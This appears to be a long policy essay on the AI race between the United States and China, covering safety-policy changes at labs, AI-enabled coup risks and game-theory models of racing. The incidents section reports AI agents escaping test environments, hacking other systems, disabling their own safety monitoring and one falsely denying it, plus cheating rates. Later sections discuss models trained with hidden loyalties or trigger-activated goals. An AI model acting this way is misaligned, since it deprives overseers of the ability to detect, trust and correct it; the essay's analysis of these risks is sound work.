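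Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this had not yet happened. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

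Besides competition, Anthropic cited three reasons for changing its policy: its tests could not establish whether models had crossed the old policy's danger thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. For example, RAND considers it currently impossible to protect a model against the most capable state hackers. A developer without competitors would also face these problems, but it would have more time to solve them. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers still think Anthropic broke its commitments.

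OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. The clause shows that OpenAI planned for competitive pressure, but does not show that it has lowered a safeguard.

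There is less evidence about testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews may mean less careful testing, but OpenAI was also automating some tests, which could let it do the same checks in less time. Researchers' accounts are more direct evidence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that several prominent safety researchers left leading laboratories in 2024, saying that commercial deadlines had taken priority over safety.

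Competition can also spread good practice. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Anthropic also says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it introduced in May 2025 at reasonable cost. Companies seem able to compete on safeguards that are cheap or that customers want. Anthropic dropped its commitment to a long pause, which is neither cheap nor something customers want.

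### Incidents and cheating rates

Companies have already disclosed failures to control their AI systems, though these were far less serious than losing control of an ASI. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

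Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of one such incident, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward.

Two cases that OpenAI described in October bear most directly on resistance to correction. Its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents went too far in trying to finish their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, the behaviour would be worrying in a more capable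 system, because people need the monitoring to find out that something has gone wrong.

The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which covers 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

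The incidents and cheating rates show that developers do not fully control their agents, but not that racing is the cause. All these companies face strong competition, yet the highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and the rates of two Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight, so competition alone cannot explain the differences. GPT-6.2 Astra, which behaved well in these tests, is also one of the most capable public models. Good behaviour in the tests therefore does not seem to require giving up capability, contrary to what the simplest models of a race assume. But a model that recognises a test might cheat less in it than in real use, and a company that publishes its failures can look worse than one that hides them.

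The case that competition weakens safety rests mainly on what companies have said about their own decisions. Those statements are somewhat credible, because companies have little to gain in reputation by admitting that they might lower their standards. But a company could also use competition as an excuse to drop a promise that is expensive to keep. Researchers could get better evidence by checking whether companies test their models for less time after a rival's release, and whether models that had less testing cause more incidents.

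### Commercial and national rivalry

Most of this evidence concerns companies, many of them in the same country, competing for customers and investors. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies refer to other developers, not to foreign governments. An American law could in principle impose the same safety rules on all American companies without an agreement with China.

Fear of China can weaken safety even if China is not racing, by blocking rules that would stop American companies from undercutting one another. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration and other critics of regulation cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Anthropic says that governments now put competitiveness ahead of safety.

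A contest between two government projects could be safer in some ways, because it would have fewer competitors and less pressure to release products. Rendall and colleagues describe a danger called the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 41%. With two developers, it would be 19%.

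But governments may be more hostile to each other than companies are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ = 2 and public capabilities, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 run about a 45% risk of disaster. Two governments with an enmity of 1 run a 42% risk, so the extra hostility cancels nearly all the benefit of having fewer competitors.

Past state programmes show that fear of a rival can drive dangerous work. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe how a secret Soviet weapons laboratory caused an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. These examples make it plausible that a national AI race would lead to shortcuts, but they can't show how large the effect would be.

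### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a wide lead partly because of the risk of losing control. It could then "cash in" part of that lead for safety work, as he puts it (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. In the model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes full precautions if its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams, so a more bitter rivalry requires a larger lead. But the model takes each team's capability as given, so it cannot show whether racing would widen the gap or provoke the rival into closing it.

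A country far enough ahead to pause for safety work would still have to choose to do so. Suppose its government puts the chance of losing control at 20% if it continues without pausing and at 10% if it first spends six months on safety. If it considers defeat by a rival as bad as losing control, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival overtakes it during those months is below about 11%. If it considers defeat half as bad, the pause is worthwhile at any chance below 25%. The belief that coming second would be intolerable makes racing seem necessary, and it also makes the leading country less willing to pause.

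How much the pause would reduce the risk of losing control matters just as much. If six months of work would reduce that risk only from 20% to 19%, the government should not accept even a 2% chance that a rival would overtake it, again assuming that defeat is as bad as losing control. So the government needs a research programme that can use the time well and a way to tell whether the research is working. The government also has to take the danger seriously. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about whether ASI would share human aims.

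The leader also has to know that it is ahead. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, though the company says it might pause in other circumstances too. It admits that it will often lack the information to judge whether it has such a lead. A race encourages secrecy, which would make that information harder to get.

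An American lead over China also differs from one company's lead over its closest competitor. If the best American developer paused for six months, another American company might overtake it within weeks. The country could use its lead to slow down only if the government made all American developers do so together, or if they agreed to. Aschenbrenner avoids this difficulty by assuming a single national project, but that would give very few people control of ASI.

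On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Pausing general release costs a company sales, but the company can still train stronger models and use them for its own research, where an intelligence explosion would begin. If the pause lasts after a competitor releases a better model, it will be stronger evidence that a leading company will give up some of its speed.

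## How racing could weaken democratic institutions

Even if a country kept control of its ASI, whoever gave the ASI its orders could use it to defeat the country's own army and stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman therefore count the end of American democracy among the dangers of an American ASI project, although the usual reason given for racing is to defend democracy.

### Why an ASI could escape checks and balances

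Democratic constitutions divide power between institutions that can block one another. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, traces the idea back to the Greek historian Polybius. He thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each stop the others from seizing control. Defending the new American Constitution in 1788, James Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition".

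AI Frontiers asks how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled an artificial superintelligence, or how courts could enforce a ruling against it. Courts have no soldiers of their own, so a ruling would have no effect if the agency ignored it and nobody could make it comply.

Katzke and Futerman also draw on *Bounding Power* (2024), an article by the political scientist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh about ASI and republican constitutions. In the republican tradition, citizens are safe only if nobody, including their own government, has unlimited power over them. ASI might give its controllers so much power that no constitution could limit them. The best outcome would then be "enlightened despotism", in which the rulers happened to be wise and kind.

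One possible remedy is to build an ASI that puts constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. But people would have to agree on those principles and test whether the system followed them. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a race would leave enough time for this, or that a secret project would allow enough public debate.

This argument assumes an ASI that could defeat any army, but a coup might require much less. A state must be able to prevent retaliation to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, but nuclear weapons do not protect a country from its own leaders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that past plotters have succeeded with only a few battalions when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. AI might therefore be strong enough to end a democracy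 even if it were too weak to win the race in Aschenbrenner's sense.

### Replacing the people a ruler depends on

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AI could remove this check on power in three ways.

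A leader could replace people with AI systems that openly obey the leader alone. This could begin without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. The robots later obey an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. A president could also replace civil servants with AI, including those who run elections. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work.

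The head of an AI company could also order the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successor, until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a certain trigger appears. Doing this to a leading company's main model would currently take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice, but if AI did the research, there might be no human colleagues to notice.

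Finally, a few people could keep the strongest AI systems for themselves and use them to hack the army's robots, design and build drones in secret, or plan a campaign to remove legal limits on their power. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI were improving very quickly, a few executives or officials could have far better AI than anyone else during those months.

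A race would make all three more likely. Armed forces that feared falling behind would have a reason to deploy robots before settling whom the robots should obey. A government worried about foreign spies would let fewer people see the best models, and would have an excuse to keep legislators and outside experts away from them.

These scenarios are projections, and nobody has yet used AI to seize control of a country. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that its scenarios required AI far more advanced than the systems of the time. AI systems' loyalties, hidden or open, would also matter much less if governments and armies did not rely on AI. There is firmer evidence about coups in general. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though very few in established democracies.

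### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone build a hidden loyalty into an AI system. No single person should be able to command enough military AI to take over the country. Armed forces could prevent this by keeping the normal chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of robots, or by requiring several people to approve large operations. A more speculative proposal would ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens.

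Developers would also need ways to enforce these rules. Independent auditors could search a model, its training data and its code for hidden loyalties. A developer could record a digital fingerprint of a finished model, store copies in several places and check later that nobody had altered the model. These measures have to work against the company's most senior executives, who normally decide who gets access.

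Forethought's other recommendations would give more people the means to resist. Developers would tell legislators from all major parties what their best systems can do, including those used only internally. They would protect whistleblowers and share AI that is good at strategy with auditors, opposition parties and, where safe, the public. They would give strong hacking tools first to the people who defend important computer systems, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

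Some of these safeguards conflict with other aims. A robot that refuses illegal orders has to judge what is legal, and in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about that. It would also sometimes have to resist its commanders, which is dangerous if its judgement is bad. Forethought suggests a remote off-switch that works independently of the AI's judgement, but a plotter who controlled the switch could disable the forces defending the government. Sharing powerful AI more widely also gives foreign spies more chances to steal it.

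A determined leader could remove many of the protections. Forethought thinks they would still help, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and because a president acting alone cannot change a contract with a supplier. The second reason assumes that the government lets the supplier refuse.

### The Manhattan Project and the garrison state

The American project to build the atomic bomb is the usual model for a national AI project, and it largely escaped democratic oversight. It cost about $30 billion in today's money, according to AI Frontiers, and employed more than 100,000 people. Officials hid the spending in the army's budget and told only a few congressional leaders its purpose. In 1943, when a Senate committee led by Harry Truman began to ask about it, the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. Truman learned the details only after he became president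 in April 1945, less than four months before he used the bomb.

Congress regained much of its influence after the war. In 1946 it put atomic energy under a civilian commission and created a powerful joint committee to oversee it. Power over the bomb's use is still concentrated in the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. But the officials who had controlled the bomb in secret could not easily keep that control when peace came, because the bomb was of little use against Congress. They could not use it to arrest legislators, count votes or replace civil servants. Officials with an ASI might be able to use it in these ways, and so keep their control.

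Some scholars feared that constant military danger would change the country more deeply. In his 1941 article *The Garrison State*, the political scientist Harold Lasswell described a future in which "specialists on violence" became the most powerful group in society. Rulers would direct the economy towards war and rely heavily on propaganda. They would replace elections with plebiscites, in which people could show support for their rulers but not choose between candidates. Lasswell presented this as a possibility to watch for.

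The United States spent four decades in a dangerous rivalry with the Soviet Union without becoming a garrison state. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) attributes this to a political system that was easy to obstruct, interest groups that opposed heavy taxes and controls, and a widespread distrust of strong government. Congress rejected universal military training, and the draft ended in 1973. The government bought most of its weapons from private companies. Friedberg argues that these limits also helped the United States win by leaving it with a stronger economy than its rival.

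Most of these restraints worked because the government needed something from its citizens. AI could reduce that need.

| Restraint during the Cold War | Why the government had to respect it | What advanced AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to high taxes | It needed citizens' money and Congress's consent | A few AI companies could provide much of the revenue |
| Opposition to the draft | It needed willing soldiers | Robots could replace many of them |
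| Independent companies and universities | It needed their skills | One AI project could do most military research |
| Courts and Congress | Officials and officers obeyed them | AI systems might obey one leader instead |
| Distrust of strong government | Politicians needed votes | Voters could keep this attitude but lose the power to act on it |

The last column is a projection, but the point about taxes has a precedent. Forethought compares AI revenue to oil revenue, which often makes governments less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers. AI companies might resist a president who tried to take too much control, as arms manufacturers and other businesses did in the Cold War. But a company powerful enough to do that could also threaten the government.

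All five restraints still exist, and they would be most useful before AI replaced the people they depend on. For example, while the army is still made up of humans who respect Congress's decisions, Congress can refuse to fund robot soldiers that obey only the president. If a crash programme delivered the robots before Congress acted, Congress might have no bargaining power left.

### The danger from an authoritarian winner

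Advocates of racing can accept much of this and still argue that the alternative is worse. A democratic country starts with courts, elections, a free press and officials who are used to obeying the law, and some of these might survive the arrival of ASI. China's leaders already have few checks on their power. If China gained a decisive advantage, it could impose its will on every democracy, including those that had never tried to build ASI, and their citizens would have no vote in its decisions and no court to appeal to.

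Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, but they object that the United States might not remain democratic. Forethought warns that the plotters of a coup in the leading country might be able to control the rest of the world and stay in power indefinitely. Such a coup could therefore be as bad for everyone else as a Chinese victory.

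A crash programme could make the United States more likely to build ASI before China, but also make a coup more likely. As a simplified example, suppose that without such a programme the United States has a 50% chance of building ASI first, and a 10% chance of a coup if it does. Suppose also that if the United States doesn't build it first, China does and ends American democracy. American democracy's overall chance of surviving is therefore 45% (0.5 × 0.9). If a crash programme raises the chance of building ASI first to 80%, it improves democracy's chances only if the risk of a coup after an American victory stays below about 44%, because 0.8 × 0.56 is about 0.45.

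That threshold falls quickly if China is a smaller threat. If, without an American crash programme, there was a 25% chance that China would build ASI first and a 25% chance that nobody would build it, democracy would have a 70% chance of surviving. The programme would then help only if the risk of a coup was below 12.5%. If China was certain to build ASI whenever the United States didn't, but nuclear deterrence would save American democracy in half of those cases, the threshold would be 25%.

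Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the calculation shows why someone who believes that China is racing hard and that ASI would defeat nuclear deterrence could rationally accept a large risk of a coup. The public evidence that China is running a crash programme is weak, and there are good reasons to doubt that ASI could quickly defeat nuclear deterrence. Both points make it harder to justify accepting a high risk of a coup. For countries without nuclear weapons, such as Taiwan, the danger from China does not depend on whether deterrence survives.

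### One national project or several

A government could try to win the race by merging its leading AI companies into one project. Hadshar and Davidson weighed this option in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end the competition between Western companies that tempts them to neglect safety. It could probably also afford better protection against spies.

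A national project's effect on the race with China is much less clear. Combining all the companies' chips would speed up the work and might widen the American lead, but bureaucracy could slow it down. China might also respond with a national project of its own or try harder to steal the models. Forethought adds that a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, even with a large lead.

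The effect of a single project on power within the country is easier to predict. When several developers compete, each has the skill and motive to expose another's misconduct, and each has to sell its AI to outsiders to stay in business. A single project would have no competitor able to check its systems for hidden loyalties. Its own checks would be unreliable because it might run them with AI that had the same loyalties.

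Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of supplying secretly disloyal systems. If one developer supplies the whole army, there is a 5% chance that all of it is disloyal. If three developers supply a third each, the chance that most of the army is disloyal falls to about 0.7%. But the chance that at least one third is disloyal rises to about 14%, and a third of an army could be enough for a coup if the rest did not resist. Several suppliers are therefore safer only if the loyal forces would fight back. The suppliers would also need to use different AI to design their weapons, or one hidden loyalty could spread to all of them.

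Forethought tentatively concludes that a single AI project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls the question very uncertain. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) adds a strategic reason to agree, arguing that the United States can beat China at frontier AI but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian government is already set up to centralise and faces no political penalty for doing so. Friedberg's account of the Cold War gives this argument some support.

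Governments have options between one secret national project and a free market. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a project run by a coalition of democracies under a temporary arrangement, with fixed voting power for each member and guarantees for countries outside it. No single president would control the ASI, but the members would have to agree quickly enough to keep up with a rival. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that some AI needs government security controls and wants to divide responsibility for them between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies.

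### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested whether an AI developer could limit how its government used its systems. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused.

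The government went well beyond ending a contract. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

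The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticising it and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling let the Pentagon choose another supplier but not punish Anthropic outside the disputed contract. On 25 September, a different court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that restricted models could shut down during a military operation.

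Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision would expose companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

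The case can support opposite conclusions about democracy. Voters did not elect Anthropic, and an elected government has a reasonable claim to decide how its armed forces use lawful tools. But Forethought recommends contracts that let developers and governments restrain each other, and Anthropic's terms were one such restraint. The government's demand covered only lawful uses, but that limit is weak if the law does not yet address what AI makes possible. For example, AI might let an agency cheaply analyse millions of citizens' records, a task for which it could never have hired enough people.

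The dispute also shows that having several developers does not guarantee a check on the government. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, which it could not have done as part of a single national project, but the Pentagon could then turn to other developers. Courts did provide a check, at least for a while, because officials still had to defend their actions before a judge.

The government's own arguments support Forethought's concern about hidden loyalties in AI models. Justice Department lawyers told Judge Lin that the Pentagon had to trust its supplier because AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that it cannot inspect them as it would hardware. For the same reason, the Pentagon would struggle to find a hidden loyalty in a model from a company it did trust.

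The public record shows a government using national security powers against a developer that set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This was not a coup, and the record does not show that competition with China caused the dispute. In a more intense race, however, officials could more easily present such limits as help for the enemy.

### China in debates over AI laws

American politicians and companies regularly cite foreign competition as a reason to avoid regulation. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who called in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They also cite a New York Times article from the following month, which reported Trump's view that a smart president is all it takes to rein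 in AI. Madison designed the Constitution on the assumption that a smart president is not a sufficient safeguard.

Congress has not always accepted competition with China as a reason to limit AI regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with the country's adversaries.

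States continued to legislate. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. This requirement begins to fill a gap Forethought identified in April 2025, when developers had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do.

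These laws deal mainly with accidents, cyberattacks and weapons that could kill many people. They do not cover whom a military robot should obey or how many people must approve its orders. A US state could not set such rules for the federal armed forces. Only Congress could write them into law, and by early December 2026 it had not passed a general law on the most advanced AI. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

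It is hard to tell how much of that inaction comes from fear of China. Congress is slow to regulate most new technologies, and AI companies would have lobbied against costly rules even without a foreign rival. The Senate's vote suggests that legislators will reject the race argument to protect something they value, in this case the states' right to make their own laws. They would find the argument harder to reject when considering rules on military AI, because those rules would limit the systems that advocates of racing consider most urgent.

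## Whether the rivals are trapped: the game theory of the race

Congress would probably accept limits on military AI more readily if China accepted them too. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement on such limits wouldn't last, because each country would gain too much by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman think both countries would keep it as long as each trusted the other. The disagreement is about which of two simple games the race resembles.

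### The two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The table shows made-up payoffs for the United States, where higher numbers are better. China's payoffs mirror them.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **US races** | 12 | 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It therefore races in either case, and so does China. Each ends up with 1 instead of the 10 it would get if both held back. Promises don't help, because each side would gain by breaking its own.

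Katzke and Futerman lower one payoff, the one for a country that races alone, from 12 to 2. They think even that country would face war, loss of control of AI and the end of its democracy.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **US races** | 2 | 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. The United States now does better by holding back if China holds back (10 against 2) and by racing if China races (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, both sides holding back and both sides racing. In each, neither side would gain by changing only its own choice.

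The table printed in *The Manhattan Trap* has the 2 and the 0 reversed, so the lone racer gets 0 and the country that held back gets 2. With those numbers, a country would do better by holding back whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman write that a state should race if its rival does, so the printed entries are almost certainly a mistake.

### How much trust restraint requires

Let *q* be the chance that China holds back. The United States can then expect a payoff of 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing. Holding back is better if 10*q* > 1 + *q*, so *q* must be above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side could keep an agreement even if it was far from certain that the other was keeping it.

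The threshold is low because these payoffs make winning the race almost as bad as losing it. If they are read as chances of survival, with 10 as certain survival and 0 as certain ruin, a lone racer has a 20% chance of survival. Two equal racers have a 10% chance each, because each wins half the time and coming under a rival's total control counts as ruin, as it does in Katzke and Futerman's account. On this reading, a country that won the race would still have an 80% chance of ruin, far more than Katzke and Futerman claim. They meant the numbers only as an illustration.

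If the winner's chance of survival is *v*, the same calculation gives a threshold of *v*/(2 − *v*).

| Winner's chance of survival | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11% |
| 51% | 34% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 82% |

The second row uses the earlier example of three barriers, each with an 80% chance of success. A government that was fairly confident it would survive winning the race would have to trust its rival a great deal. *Against racing to AGI* warns against putting much weight on anything but the order of the numbers in such tables. The order is enough to tell the two games apart, but how much trust is needed depends on their exact values.

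Every row of the table is still a trust dilemma, because a state that wants only security, as defensive realists assume, would not take even a small risk to build ASI if nobody else were building it.

### A model that counts the gains

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, weigh the gains from coming first against the dangers. Two states each choose between a careful pace and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The model has four quantities:

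- *A* is the payoff to the state that develops AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other state, which can still adopt the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a careful state beats a racing one. It is below one half.
- *c* is the expected harm to both states if either of them races.

If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. Racing against a careful rival raises a state's chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth **G = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)** before subtracting the harm. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if G is greater than *c* and a trust dilemma if G is less than *c*.

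Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Then G is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows the payoffs to the United States for two levels of harm.

| | Formula | *c* = 10 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | (*A* + *B*)/2 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the US races | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 51 |
| Only China races | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 19 |
| Both race | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* | 50 | 35 |
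| Type of game | | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |

When the harm is 10, the United States does better by racing, whether China is careful (66 versus 60) or races (50 versus 34). When the harm is 25, the United States does better by being careful if China is careful (60 versus 51) and by racing if China races (35 versus 19).

The amount of trust the second case requires can be derived from Abraham and colleagues' payoffs, though they do not calculate it. If China is careful, the United States gains *c* − G by being careful too. If China races, the United States loses G by being careful. If *q* is the probability that China will be careful, being careful is better for the United States when *q*(*c* − G) > (1 − *q*)G, which simplifies to ***q* > G/*c***. With G at 16 and *c* at 25, the United States would have to be more than 64% sure that China would be careful. With *c* at 10, the ratio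 is 1.6, so no amount of trust would be enough, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The threshold is much higher than 11% because a state loses much more from misplaced trust in this example. In Katzke and Futerman's table, a state loses 1 if it wrongly trusts its rival and gains 8 if it rightly does. Here it loses 16 or gains 9. Restraint also has a different meaning in each model. Katzke and Futerman use it to mean that nobody builds ASI. In the RAND model somebody always develops AGI, so a careful state's chance of coming first falls from 50% to 30% if its rival races.

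When the threshold is above 50%, a government with no idea what its rival would do should race. In the RAND model, such a government should be careful only if *c* is more than twice G, which here means more than 32. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two governments could establish trust simply by showing each other that they were rational, but each would also have to know what the other expected, because racing is rational for a government that expects its rival to race.

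### How likely a disaster would have to be

Hunter Ash, an opponent of a pause, argued in 2026 that restraint makes sense only if the chance of AI causing a catastrophe is "well north of 50%". He reasoned that if a rival secretly built an AI it could control, the side that had held back could not retaliate. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this argument and calculates a threshold in reply.

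In the essay's model, nothing changes if nobody builds ASI. If one state builds it, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe in which everyone loses *D*, and otherwise the builder gains *W*. Building ASI while the rival holds back is a mistake if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, if *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and at 99 times as bad, it is 1%.

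The harm from losing the race does not appear in this formula, so the essay concludes that fear of losing cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but fear of losing does raise how much trust is needed, so Ash's worry remains important even in a trust dilemma. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, the model's payoffs imply that a state should hold back when it is at least 44% sure its rival will too. If defeat is five times as bad, it would have to be 71% sure.

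### Playing more than once

Governments can change course as they learn what their rivals are doing. If two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma with no known last round, each can threaten to punish cheating by racing from then on. Patient players may then cooperate. If they know which round is the last, both will cheat in it because nobody can punish them afterwards. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

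In the repeated version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI may arrive in any round, and its arrival ends the game. A state that cheats just before AGI arrives can therefore escape punishment. If AGI arrives later, the rival will have had time to start racing too.

A simplified calculation, which ignores profits from AI before AGI arrives, shows when cheating is worthwhile. Let *r* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. A state that cheats gains G only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, so its expected gain is *r*G. After that both states race, and both expect to suffer the harm *c* when AGI arrives. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if *r*G is greater than *c*. In the example with G at 16 and *c* at 10, *r* would have to be above 62.5%. So even a prisoner's dilemma allows cooperation while AGI is far away, because the threat of a race is enough to deter cheating.

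A round is the time a state takes to notice that its rival is cheating. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any month and a state can detect cheating within a month, *r* is 10% and cooperation holds. If detection takes ten months, *r* is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and cooperation fails. As AGI gets closer, the monthly chance rises, so states have to detect cheating faster for cooperation to hold.

In the full model, cooperation is easier if careful development earns more than racing before AGI arrives, perhaps because racing causes accidents that put customers off. But racing may also give a company better products to sell, which would make cheating more attractive.

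Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between the United States and China would give the highest economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other instead. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated play, and the option of striking first, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

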